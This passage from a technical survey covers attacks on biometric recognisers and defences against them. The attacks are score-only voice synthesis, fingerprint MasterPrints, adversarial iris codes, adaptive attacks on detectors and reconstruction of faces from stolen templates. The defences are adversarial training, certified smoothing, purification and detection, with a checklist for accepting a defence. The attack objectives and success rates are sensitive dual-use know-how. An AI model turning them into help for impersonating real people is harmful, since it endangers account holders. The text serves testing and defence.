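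*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that generates new speech using only similarity scores, without a recording of the victim, so it belongs to neither group. The researchers adapted a text-to-speech network to turn an embedding into speech with nearly the same embedding. The attacker can then search among embeddings, which have far fewer dimensions than a waveform.

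This search succeeded against each of five recent recognisers for all 100 voices tested. It took about 300 queries on average at the EER threshold and 800 at a stricter one. The same search on raw samples, with no limit on the change, took 6,300 and 13,600 queries respectively.

A second version sends 50 fixed clips and calculates the victim's embedding from the scores, much like the attack that finds a matching face from 100 comparisons. It succeeded in 62% to 92% of attempts at the EER threshold, depending on the recogniser, and in 17% to 60% at the stricter one. The EER threshold is lenient because a recogniser with an EER of 1% accepts one stranger in a hundred at that threshold.

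All these queries go to the victim's account, so a lockout after a few failures would stop the attack unless the attacker can get scores another way, such as from a device they control. Hwang and colleagues tested only open models, because commercial providers did not give them permission.

### Fingerprints that match many people

A full fingerprint is highly distinctive, but a phone's sensor may capture only part of it. In one standard set of partial prints, each image covers a square about 7 millimetres wide. Users don't place a finger in the same spot every time, so the phone stores several partial prints at enrolment and accepts a new one that matches any of them.

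Every stored print gives a stranger another chance. With n fingers enrolled, k partial prints of each and q attempts, the system makes M = n × k × q comparisons. If p is the FMR of one comparison, the formula used earlier for database searches gives the risk:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

Suppose a user enrols two fingers with 12 partial prints each, and the phone allows five attempts. That makes 120 comparisons. A stranger has a 1.2% chance of getting in if the FMR is 1 in 10,000, and an 11.3% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. To keep the risk over all five attempts at 1 in 10,000, the FMR of a single comparison would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million.

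Here too, the comparisons are not fully independent. Partial prints of one finger overlap, so a print that doesn't match one often won't match the next. The true risk from an ordinary stranger is therefore probably lower than if the comparisons were independent, and it cannot exceed M × p.

An attacker can raise the risk by choosing the print. A *MasterPrint* is a real or synthetic partial print that matches unusually many people, the fingerprint counterpart of a master face. The first synthetic MasterPrints were only sets of minutiae, which an attacker cannot show to a sensor. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues generated complete images. They trained a network to turn 100 numbers into a fingerprint image, then ran an evolutionary search for three days, adjusting the numbers to match as many people as possible. The search used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, and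 the final test used 360 people whose prints had not been used in the search.

The table gives the share of people matched when the system stores 12 partial prints of one finger. The formula above gives the figures for ordinary prints.

| FMR of one comparison | One ordinary print | One MasterPrint | One DeepMasterPrint | Five ordinary prints | Five MasterPrints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.88% | 1.11% | 0.60% | 6.88% |
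| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 6.60% | 22.50% | 5.8% | 30.69% |
| 1 in 100 | 11.4% | 33.40% | 76.67% | 45.3% | 77.92% |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the DeepMasterPrint matched about 19 times as many people as an ordinary print would. Dividing its 22.5% success rate by the FMR gives 225, but that overstates the attack's advantage because each person has 12 stored prints, which give an ordinary print more chances to match too. At the strictest setting, 1.11% is only four people, so the comparison with the older MasterPrint there means little.

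The attack was weaker on matchers that the search had not used. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a DeepMasterPrint matched 2.78% of people on Bozorth3, an older open-source matcher, and 3.61% on a newer commercial one, Innovatrics. Bontrager and colleagues say that it matched around 30 times as often as an average fingerprint on Bozorth3. That ratio appears to compare the match rate for 12 stored prints with the FMR for one. The ratio is between two and three if the 12-print result is compared with the rate calculated for 12 prints.

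A tester should enrol people exactly as the product does and count how many people a print matches. An FMR for pairs of partial prints understates the risk, because the product stores several partial prints per person and a match with any one of them is enough. An attacker must still turn the picture into a fake finger that the sensor accepts, and these match rates do not include that step.

### Changing an iris code through its filters

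An iris system finds the ring around the pupil and unrolls it into a rectangle. A mask marks eyelids, reflections and other areas to ignore. The software then applies *Gabor filters*, small wave patterns of different widths, at many positions. Each filter multiplies the nearby pixels by its weights and adds up the results, and the system keeps only the sign:

bit = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0, otherwise 0

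A small change to the pixels flips a bit if the sum was already close to zero. However, taking the sign blocks a gradient attack, because each bit stays constant until it flips, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker also cannot choose which bits to flip and then draw a matching iris, because the filters overlap, which makes the bits depend on one another, and many codes correspond to no real picture.

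OSIRIS, an open-source iris system with six Gabor filters, has no usable gradient. In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a surrogate network, which does have one, to imitate OSIRIS's codes. They trained it on 10,000 iris pictures and their masks, and its error rate was below 2%. *Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition* (2019) uses a surrogate for the same reason.

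The attack took repeated gradient-sign steps. The test set held 3,040 pictures of 231 people. Two codes matched if at most 32% of their bits differed, which corresponds to an FMR of about one in a million. The table gives the success rates for steps of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Maximum number of steps | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 57.3% | 49.5% |
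| 100 | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

Successful dodging took 27 steps on average, enough to change any pixel by at most about 7 of the 255 brightness levels. Successful impersonation took 50 steps on average, enough for a change of at most about 13 levels. Impersonation is harder because the attacker has to change particular bits, while a dodger can flip whichever are easiest.

The researchers also tested a system that compares only 1,024 randomly chosen bits. When the attacker did not know which bits these were, dodging still worked but took 46 steps on average instead of 27.

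These rates probably overstate the threat to a real iris scanner. By the paper's definitions, the surrogate, not OSIRIS, produces the altered picture's code for the final comparison, and an attack can exploit errors in the surrogate that the real filters do not share. Soleymani and colleagues call their examples physical, but they altered the unrolled rectangle, which exists only inside the software. An attacker would need to transfer the change to a picture of the whole eye or to a printed contact lens, and the system would have to find the same iris ring again. A tester should run each altered eye picture through the product's complete software, from finding the iris to comparing the codes.

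## Hardening the recogniser

A developer whose recogniser fails the tests above has four main options. Adversarial training changes the network, and certification limits how far an embedding can move. Purification cleans each picture before recognition, and detection picks out the pictures that look altered. Each option reduces accuracy, adds computing time or does both, and each has looked stronger in its first tests than in later ones.

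### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to recognise the altered pictures. Yang and colleagues write the objective for face recognition as a minimum over a maximum:

min over f and W of the average over i of [ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W) ]

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ the person it shows and ηᵢ the change to it. W holds one list of numbers for each person in the training set, and the loss L is small when the embedding points towards the right person's list. With ArcFace's loss, for example, θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and person j's list, a is a scaling factor and m is an extra angle that makes the task harder:

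L = −log [ exp(a·cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(a·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(a·cos θⱼ)) ], summing over all j other than y

Yang and colleagues approximated the maximum with nine PGD steps of 1/255, within a limit of 8/255, then updated the network on the altered photographs. Training therefore takes about ten times as much computation, because each update needs about ten forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

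Developers discard W after training because a bank's customers are not in it. The network was trained only on attacks against people in its training set, so its resistance has to carry over to people outside that set.

The table gives the benchmark's results from 2020. The last two columns show the median change needed for dodging, in brightness steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the outputs for a picture and its altered version.

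| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | L∞ change (BIM attack) | L2 change divided by √n (C&W attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 recognisers) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 2.38 |

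Adversarial training with PGD raised the L∞ change needed for a successful attack to between 6 and 10 times that for the undefended recognisers. For L2 changes, which were not used in training, the factor was only 2.4 to 3.8. These figures may overstate the protection, since BIM ran for only 20 steps.

The 91% accuracy comes from the threshold that gives the fewest errors overall, which is far too lenient for a login. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested four adversarially trained recognisers from the same software library at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. They rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs, far above the 5% that NIST recommends as a maximum. An undefended recogniser in the same paper rejected 0.3% at a stricter setting, but it had different training data, so hardening may not explain the whole gap.

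### Certified robustness

A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a certain size, the *certified radius*, can alter the decision on a given picture. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a change that the attack missed could still alter the decision.

The most widely applicable method is *randomized smoothing*. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages their embeddings:

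g(x) = E[f(x + z)], where each number in z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Two almost identical pictures produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so their averages must be close, however erratic the network is. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, calculated how close, for systems that search collections of images. If the embeddings have length 1 and the two pictures are an L2 distance r apart, then

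‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ 4Φ(r / 2σ) − 2

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

Suppose a bank accepts a probe if its averaged embedding lies within 1.0 of the reference, and a genuine customer's probe lies at 0.6. To make the system reject her, a change to the picture would have to move the average by more than the margin m = 0.4. Setting the bound equal to m and solving for r gives the certified radius:

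R = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/4)

With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.5 × 0.253, or about 0.127. An impostor's picture at a distance of 1.4 has the same margin on the other side of the limit, so no change smaller than 0.127 could get it accepted.

This radius is very small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, it allows a change of 0.17 brightness steps per colour value, less than the typical error from rounding to a whole step (0.29). The C&W attacks in the table above needed a median L2 change of 0.41 to 0.65 at that picture size to evade undefended recognisers. Certifying a radius of 0.41 at the same noise level would require a margin of 1.18. An accepted probe cannot have a margin above 1.0, so the bank could not certify any accepted probe at that radius.

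More noise would raise the radius if the margin stayed the same. With a margin of 0.4, a radius of 0.41 needs σ = 0.81, or noise of about 206 brightness steps, which would obscure most of the face. The averaged embeddings of different people would then move closer together, and the margin would shrink. Changes beyond the certified radius may fail, but the proof does not cover them.

For a system that names the closest reference, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, use the distance from the averaged embedding g to the boundary between the two closest references, c₁ and c₂:

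γ = (‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

The published formula squares the distance in the denominator, apparently by mistake, which overstates the certified radius whenever the two references are less than 1 apart. Anyone who reuses the method should correct the formula.

Smoothing is also slow, because the system can only estimate the average embedding by running many noisy copies of the image through the network. Under Wu and colleagues' error bound, about 3,500 copies keep the estimate of a 512-number embedding within 0.1 of the true average with 99.9% probability. The system must subtract that possible error from the margin, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.127 to 0.095. If one pass through the network takes 5 milliseconds and the copies run one after another, each login would take more than 17 seconds. Running them in parallel is faster. On a graphics processor, Pautov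 and colleagues needed 0.04 seconds per image with a setting of 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000, but their network was much smaller than those used for face recognition.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduced the number of passes needed to certify an image classifier's answer from 1,950 to one, though choosing the answer still took 50. The one-pass certificate approved 56% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it allows up to 5% of future inputs, on average, to be approved even though an attacker has changed the answer. That average assumes that the original images resemble a calibration set. The guarantee is poorly suited to a login, where an attacker who can choose the account and the photograph may look for cases in which the certificate fails.

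*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling by using a *1-Lipschitz* network, whose output can never move further than its input. One pass gives both the embedding and the certificate. The certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before scaling, because a longer embedding has to move further to turn through the same angle. Standard face training gave a very small radius, so the researchers developed a different training method to enlarge it. In Kim and colleagues' test, the resulting recogniser wrongly rejected 16% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. That rate is far lower than for the adversarially trained networks, but still more than three times NIST's recommended maximum.

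A certificate holds only for the kind of change it measures. An L2 radius for pixels does not cover a face that looks slightly older or turns a little to one side. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies smoothing to such attributes instead, with the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities, under noise, of the most likely identity and the runner-up. This formula needs a fixed list of identities, and its radius in turn gives no protection against changes to individual pixels. The full title of *Position* (2025) states the general caution: certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

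### Cleaning the picture

*Purification* is meant to remove the attacker's change before the picture reaches the recogniser. It leaves the recogniser unchanged, so the operator can add this defence to a purchased product and keep the stored templates.

The simplest methods discard fine detail. JPEG compression rounds off small variations within blocks of pixels, and bit-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels spaced 17 steps apart, a change of one or two steps usually disappears. But 127 rounds to 119 and 128 rounds to 136, so an attacker who knows the levels can turn a change of one step into a change of 17. In the benchmark, neither method gave real protection against the C&W attack.

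Random resizing and padding did better in the same test. A well-informed attacker would average over the random choices, but the benchmark's attacks did not, so the figure of 1.86 is probably too high.

A learned denoiser is a network that developers train on pairs of altered and clean pictures. It can remove patterns like those it has seen, but may leave others in place. Diffusion-based cleaning does not need examples of attacks. The system first mixes the picture with noise,

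x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

and a diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, redrawing the picture as a typical face. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness steps, many times larger than a typical perturbation. Noise alone would not neutralise the attack, though, because random changes mostly cancel. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 37,632 inputs, a coordinated change of 2 steps moves the sum nearly ten times as far as random noise of 40 steps. The protection comes from the redrawing, which replaces the fine detail that carried the attack.

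Redrawing is risky for face recognition because fine detail also distinguishes one person from another. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation, but too much makes the model draw a plausible face that is no longer the customer's, so the operator has to measure the FNMR at each noise level. Redrawing may also take dozens of passes per picture through a network much larger than the recogniser.

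To limit the harm to genuine users, some systems purify only the images that a detector has flagged. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that purifying real images as well would lead to high false reject rates. Attackers have adapted too. Kim and colleagues compared their generated faces with a 2025 method designed specifically to weaken diffusion purification.

### Detecting altered pictures

A detector is a second network that classifies a picture as genuine or adversarial. It usually learns to recognise the attacks in its training set and misses others. FaceGuard, which Deb, Liu and Jain described in 2020, addresses this by generating its own attacks. During training, one network keeps producing new adversarial faces, a detector learns to tell them from real ones, and a purifier learns to undo the changes. In use, the purifier processes the pictures that the detector flags.

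FaceGuard's reported detection accuracy was 99.81% on six types of attack that it had not seen in training. With the whole system in place, ArcFace accepted 77.46% of genuine pairs under attack at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, up from 34.27% without it. ArcFace still rejected more than a fifth of the genuine pairs, so repairing an altered picture is evidently harder than detecting one. Repair matters more for a watch list than at a login, where the system can ask for another photograph.

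Detection accuracy is also a poor guide to daily operation, because attacks are rare. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine pictures. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 50 is real. Locking accounts automatically would then do more harm than the attacks. Asking for a new picture or a second authenticator would be proportionate.

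### Attacks that know the defence

All these results depend on what the attacker knew. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. The six attacks used to test FaceGuard were new to its detector, but none was designed to evade it. The table shows how an adaptive attacker would deal with each kind of defence.

| Defence | Why a standard attack stalls | What an adaptive attacker does |
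|---|---|---|
| JPEG or bit-depth reduction | Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere | Rounds the picture as usual, but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient |
| Random resizing or added noise | Each gradient suits only one random choice | Averages the gradient over many random choices |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | The gradient has to pass through many random steps | Computes it through the whole chain, or a shorter copy, and averages |
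| Detector | The attack pays no attention to the detector | Adds the detector's score to the objective |

For a detector D that flags any picture scoring above t, an impersonator could minimise

max(τ − s(f(x′), f(r)), 0) + λ · max(D(x′) − t, 0)

where λ sets the weight of the detector. The first term is zero once the recogniser accepts the picture, and the second once the detector passes it. The attack has succeeded when both are zero.

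A defence tested only against older attacks looks stronger than it is, because its developer can adjust it until those attacks fail, while the attacks stay the same. Zargarbashi et al. and Wu et al. both point to the history of image classifiers, in which new attacks repeatedly broke defences that had seemed robust. In the best-known study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

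Some results should make a tester suspicious even before anyone designs an adaptive attack. A single gradient step should not beat many small ones, and an attack prepared on a surrogate should not beat one computed on the target. A white-box attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should succeed almost every time, and if it does not, the attack is probably faulty.

### Faces that respect no perturbation limit

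Adversarial training and certificates both assume that the attacker makes a limited change to an existing picture. A generated face has no original picture, so that limit doesn't apply. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried their attack, which uses the scores from one batch of 100 comparisons, on the four adversarially trained recognisers and the certified one. They also sent faces computed using only their own model and no comparison scores. The table gives the results on LFW photographs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The ranges cover five versions of the attack, each generating faces of a different sex or ethnic group.

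| Recogniser | Genuine pairs rejected | Success with 100 comparisons | Success without comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ArcFace loss | 61.1% | 0% | 0.46–3.95% |
| PGD training, CosFace loss | 71.5% | 0% | 0.15–1.19% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 87.2% | 0% | 0.88–12.20% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 48.1% | 0% | 0.43–2.18% |
| Certified | 16.0% | 75.65–91.18% | 11.60–39.34% |

The certified recogniser did badly, but this did not contradict its certificate, which never covered such faces. A conventional attack that altered a photograph using only the recogniser's scores succeeded against it in 25.5% of attempts. The alterations had an average L2 norm of 6.7, far above the limits used in most tests.

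The zero success rates against the adversarially trained recognisers are weaker evidence of security than they appear, because recognisers that reject half or more of genuine users will also reject most attackers. The attack also did better without the recognisers' scores than with them. Kim and colleagues suspect that these scores are distributed so differently from those of the attacker's own model that they distort the attack's calculation. An attacker could respond by also using an adversarially trained model, but the experiment did not test this.

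The number of prepared faces may be another reason. A hundred faces typically reach a cosine of about 0.44, and the thresholds of these four recognisers ranged from 0.48 to 0.92. If the embeddings have 512 numbers, then by the earlier formula, k = dτ², the attacker would need between 120 and 432 faces, which is a larger but still manageable batch.

At the lenient thresholds that gave the best overall accuracy, the adversarially trained recognisers accepted faces sent without any comparisons in 4% to 83% of attempts. Much of their apparent resistance therefore came from the threshold.

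Kim and colleagues instead trained their own prototype to push different people's embeddings further apart. The training also randomly splits each embedding into two halves that must both identify the person. Between 2.5% and 15.5% of generated faces matched on the prototype, compared with at least 96% on two ordinary recognisers. The prototype's higher threshold alone cannot explain this difference, because at its value of about 0.3 to 0.4 the formula requires only 46 to 82 faces. If the unusual training makes the scores hard to interpret, an attacker who trains a model in the same way might regain much of the lost success. The prototype needs to be tested against such an attacker, and its FNMR measured, before anyone relies on it.

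### Accepting a defence

A buyer or developer can check a proposed defence in the following order, which puts the cheapest tests first.

1. Switch the defence on and reset the threshold to the operating FMR, using unaltered pictures of different people. Then measure the FNMR, for each demographic group as well as overall. Count every genuine picture that a detector refuses as a rejection. At this step, a limit of 5% would rule out all five hardened recognisers in the last table.
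2. Measure the running cost on the hardware that will be used, at the busiest hour. Include the slowest pictures, as some smoothing methods draw more samples when a decision is close. A new network also produces embeddings that cannot be compared with the old ones, so the operator must recompute every template from stored photographs or enrol everyone again.
3. Repeat the white-box tests with the defence inside the attack, for dodging and impersonation separately. Give the testers the code, the parameters and enough time to design an attack for this particular defence. They should report what they tried, including the attempts that failed. For a certified recogniser, they should also attack within the certified radius, where a single success would reveal an error in the proof or the software.
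4. Try types of attack that the developer did not use in training: the other norm, edits to age or pose, worn patterns and generated faces. Include transfer attacks made for faces, such as Yang and colleagues' landmark-guided cutout, which hides small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks at each step so that the attack does not depend on one region.
5. Run the same attacks on the undefended recogniser at the same FMR, and accept the defence only if the improvement is worth the extra false rejections and computing time.

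The result applies to one version of the system. A new network, detector or threshold calls for a new test, and so does a published attack on a similar defence.

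## Working out what a stolen template reveals

Hardening a recogniser does not protect people whose templates an intruder has already copied. An attacker who can run the same recogniser can usually reconstruct a face from the 512 numbers in a face template. This *template inversion* produces a new picture whose template is close to the stolen one. It fills in plausible hair, lighting and background rather than recovering the enrolment photograph.

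### Two ways to rebuild a face

One method is to train a network, the inverter, that maps templates to faces. The attacker collects photographs of other people, runs each photograph x through the recogniser to get its template e = f(x), and trains the inverter H on the pairs. A simplified objective has two terms:

minimise ‖H(e) − x‖² + λ · ‖f(H(e)) − e‖²

The first term makes the picture resemble the photograph, and the second makes the recogniser match it to the same person. Training takes time, but the finished inverter needs only one pass per stolen template, so it suits an attacker who has stolen a large database.

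The other method needs no training. The attacker takes a ready-made face generator G, which turns a code z into a realistic face, and searches for the code whose face best matches the stolen template:

maximise s(f(G(z)), e) over z

The attacker uses the generator so that the result looks like a face. Changing pixels freely could instead produce an adversarial example, which matches the template without looking like anybody.

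A search can still overfit to one recogniser. Jung, Park and colleagues (*Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024) run several searches at once, average the codes from the last steps of each, and use a second recogniser to choose among the results. *DiffMI* (2025) starts from 1,000 random faces, refines up to three of the closest, and stops at a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99. Searching past that point made other recognisers less likely to accept the face.

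### From NbNet to Arc2Face

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of inverting templates from deep networks. Its inverter, NbNet, built small, rather blurred pictures from FaceNet templates. Later inverters produced sharp faces by mapping templates to the codes of StyleGAN, a face generator. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added information about features such as the eyes and mouth, which earlier methods tended to smooth over.

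Generators built for other purposes have since made the attack much easier. Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024), in *Arc2Face*, retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on about 21 million pictures of a million people, so that it draws a face from an ArcFace embedding alone. They wanted to produce consistent synthetic faces, for instance as training data, but the same generator can also reconstruct a face from a stolen embedding.

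Arc2Face accepts embeddings from only one network. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, removed this limit with a linear layer, a table of 512 × 512 weights that converts another recogniser's embeddings into the kind Arc2Face expects. To fit the weights, the attacker runs the same photographs through both recognisers and does not need the parameters of the one under attack. Once the embeddings were ready, fitting the layer to 10,000 photographs took six seconds on one graphics card. With only 600 photographs, the method beat every earlier attack in the comparison on three of six recognisers.

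### Four tests of a reconstruction

A tester can compare the rebuilt face with the photograph that produced the template or with another photograph of the same person. The comparison can use the recogniser that produced the template or a different one. The four combinations correspond to different threats.

| Photograph | Recogniser | What success would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Logging in to the system that lost the template |
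| Other | Same | Logging in after the victim has enrolled again with a new photograph |
| Same | Other | Logging in to another service that holds the same photograph |
| Other | Other | Logging in to, or finding the victim in, an unrelated system |

A reconstructed face is easiest to match against the photograph the template came from, using the same recogniser, because the attacker optimised for that match. On LFW, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, NbNet's reconstructions matched the original photograph in 95.20% of cases but other photographs of the same person in only 58.05%.

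In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) built an inverter that generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately, then joins them. They compared it with CLIP-FTI and two older inverters based on StyleGAN3. The table gives success rates on LFW for ArcFace templates, again at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, with ElasticFace as the other recogniser.

| Inverter | Same photo, same recogniser | Other photo, same recogniser | Same photo, other recogniser | Other photo, other recogniser |
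|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3 | 99.8% | 69.8% | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | 98.8% | 66.0% | 89.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-FTI | 99.2% | 62.8% | 84.0% | 39.0% |
| LBFTI | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

A tester who ran only the first test would see almost no difference between these inverters. LBFTI's lead is also smaller elsewhere. On AgeDB, where each person's photographs span many years, its rebuilt faces matched other photographs in 33.0% of cases with the same recogniser and 24.9% with the other. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot get gradients from the recogniser, although training on the embedding of the rebuilt face normally requires them. ArcFace is public, so anyone can compute its gradients. Against a proprietary recogniser, the attacker might have to use a surrogate, and the rates could be lower.

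The adapter for Arc2Face does not have this problem because it needs only embeddings. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues rebuilt faces from ArcFace templates and submitted them to five other recognisers, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on LFW. Their paper also reports how often each recogniser accepts genuine pairs.

| Recogniser | Genuine pairs accepted | Rebuilt faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 92.4% |
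| Swin | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 52.5% |

RepVGG rejects almost as many real photographs as reconstructed ones, so the attack's 52.5% success rate against it is not good evidence of partial resistance. Reports on inversion should therefore give the genuine acceptance rate next to the success rate. All these figures were measured at an FMR ten times NIST's limit for logins. The researchers also submitted image files directly, whereas a real attacker would have to evade presentation or injection attack detection.

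People can recognise the rebuilt faces too. In *DiffMI*, ten participants saw a reconstruction and tried to pick the right person from three similar-looking candidates. They succeeded about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Reconstructions can still contain errors that a person would notice. The Arc2Face attack sometimes changed the victim's age or ethnicity, and it struggled with extreme poses and expressions.

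### When the attacker does not know the recogniser

An inverter trained on one recogniser's templates does not work on another's. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) took four inverters trained on ArcFace templates and tested them on templates from six other recognisers. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, at most 0.19% of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph, roughly the rate expected for a random stranger's face.

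Their own inverter combines five networks, each trained on templates from a different type of recogniser. On the same six recognisers, none of which was used to train it, its reconstructions matched the original photograph in 25% to 37% of cases and other photographs in 15% to 17%. This result is surprising and needs independent confirmation, because separately trained networks normally arrange their embeddings in unrelated ways, and a single template gives little information about how to convert one arrangement into another.

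An intruder who can copy the database may well find out which software filled it, and Mai and colleagues point out that an attacker can often buy that software.

Some image embeddings reveal much less about identity. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2, which companies use to find duplicate or manipulated pictures, and found them robust to inversion. The researchers, who work for the identity-checking company Persona, caution that a failed inversion does not prove privacy. Still, a service that only needs to spot reused images may be better off with such a network than with a face recogniser.

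### Sex, age and ethnicity

A thief can learn a lot from a stolen template without reconstructing the face. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from templates. It predicted 39 of them with more than 90% accuracy, and another 35 when they counted only the half of its predictions with the highest confidence. Hair colour, beards and glasses were among the easiest to predict, although face recognition is meant to be unaffected by them. The table shows results on LFW, where guessing would score 50%.

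| Attribute | FaceNet templates | ArcFace templates |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Senior | 99.6% | 83.9% |
| Asian | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| White | 97.4% | 73.6% |

ArcFace's lower figures are weak evidence of privacy. On CelebA, which had far more labelled pictures for training, the classifier predicted sex from ArcFace templates with 98.4% accuracy. The LFW figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers had removed about half of the labels as unreliable, and the remaining faces were probably the clearer cases.

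Removing an attribute from a template reduces recognition accuracy. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) transformed ArcFace templates until none of four types of classifier could predict sex with more than 52.5% accuracy. The system then accepted only 82.4% of genuine pairs, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Some loss is unavoidable, because if a template identifies a person perfectly, an attacker who already holds a labelled template of that person can match the two and learn the person's sex. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) tests whether protected templates also leak age, sex and race.

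### What thieves have taken so far

The best-known theft of biometric data was from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. In 2015 the agency announced that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. It said the potential to misuse the fingerprints was limited at the time but could grow as technology advanced. No one is publicly known to have used them to impersonate an employee, but this is weak reassurance because a successful impersonation might leave no trace of where the fingerprint came from.

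In 2019 researchers working with the website vpnMentor found an open database belonging to BioStar 2, a building access system from the Korean company Suprema. They reported that it held 27.8 million records, including fingerprint data on more than a million people, face recognition data, photographs and unencrypted passwords. They could also edit accounts, so an intruder could have added his own fingerprint to another person's account. Suprema later said that fewer people were affected and that its investigators had found no access by anyone else, and theft of the data has not been proven.

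Hackers did steal face images from Perceptics, a subcontractor of US Customs and Border Protection, in the same year. The subcontractor had copied travellers' pictures to its own network without permission. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security put the number at about 184,000 and found that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web. In 2024 a website claimed to hold more than a million records from Outabox, an Australian company whose kiosks scanned faces at club entrances. It said the records included face recognition data, driving licence scans and signatures. Police arrested a man on suspicion of blackmail over the threat to publish the records, but no one is publicly known to have logged in with a stolen face.

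Much of this data needed no inversion, because the operators had kept pictures. Protecting templates achieves little if the enrolment photographs are stored with them. An operator who needs the photographs to compute new templates after changing the recognition network should keep them offline, encrypted under a separate key.

### Why encryption and hashing are not enough

Encrypting the database is still worthwhile, as long as the key is stored somewhere else. But the server has to decrypt templates to compare them. Identification exposes the most data, because one search of a million people requires decrypting all million templates, about two gigabytes, and a busy system will probably keep them decrypted in memory all day. Mai and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to trigger decryption by trying to log in, and then capture the template.

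A cryptographic hash would need no key, but it cannot tolerate noise. To allow for noise, the server could hash every code close to the probe and look for a match with the stored hash. In the earlier example of a 512-bit code in which each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, covering up to five flipped bits would mean computing about 290 billion hashes for one login. The system would still reject about 40% of genuine users, because their codes would differ in more than five places.

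### What secure hardware solves

A phone can check a user's identity without a central database of templates. A well-designed phone keeps the template and performs the comparison inside a protected processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, or a protected mode of the main processor, such as ARM's TrustZone. Apps receive only the result, so a bank whose app uses this check never holds the template. To steal many users' templates, a thief would have to break into each phone separately.

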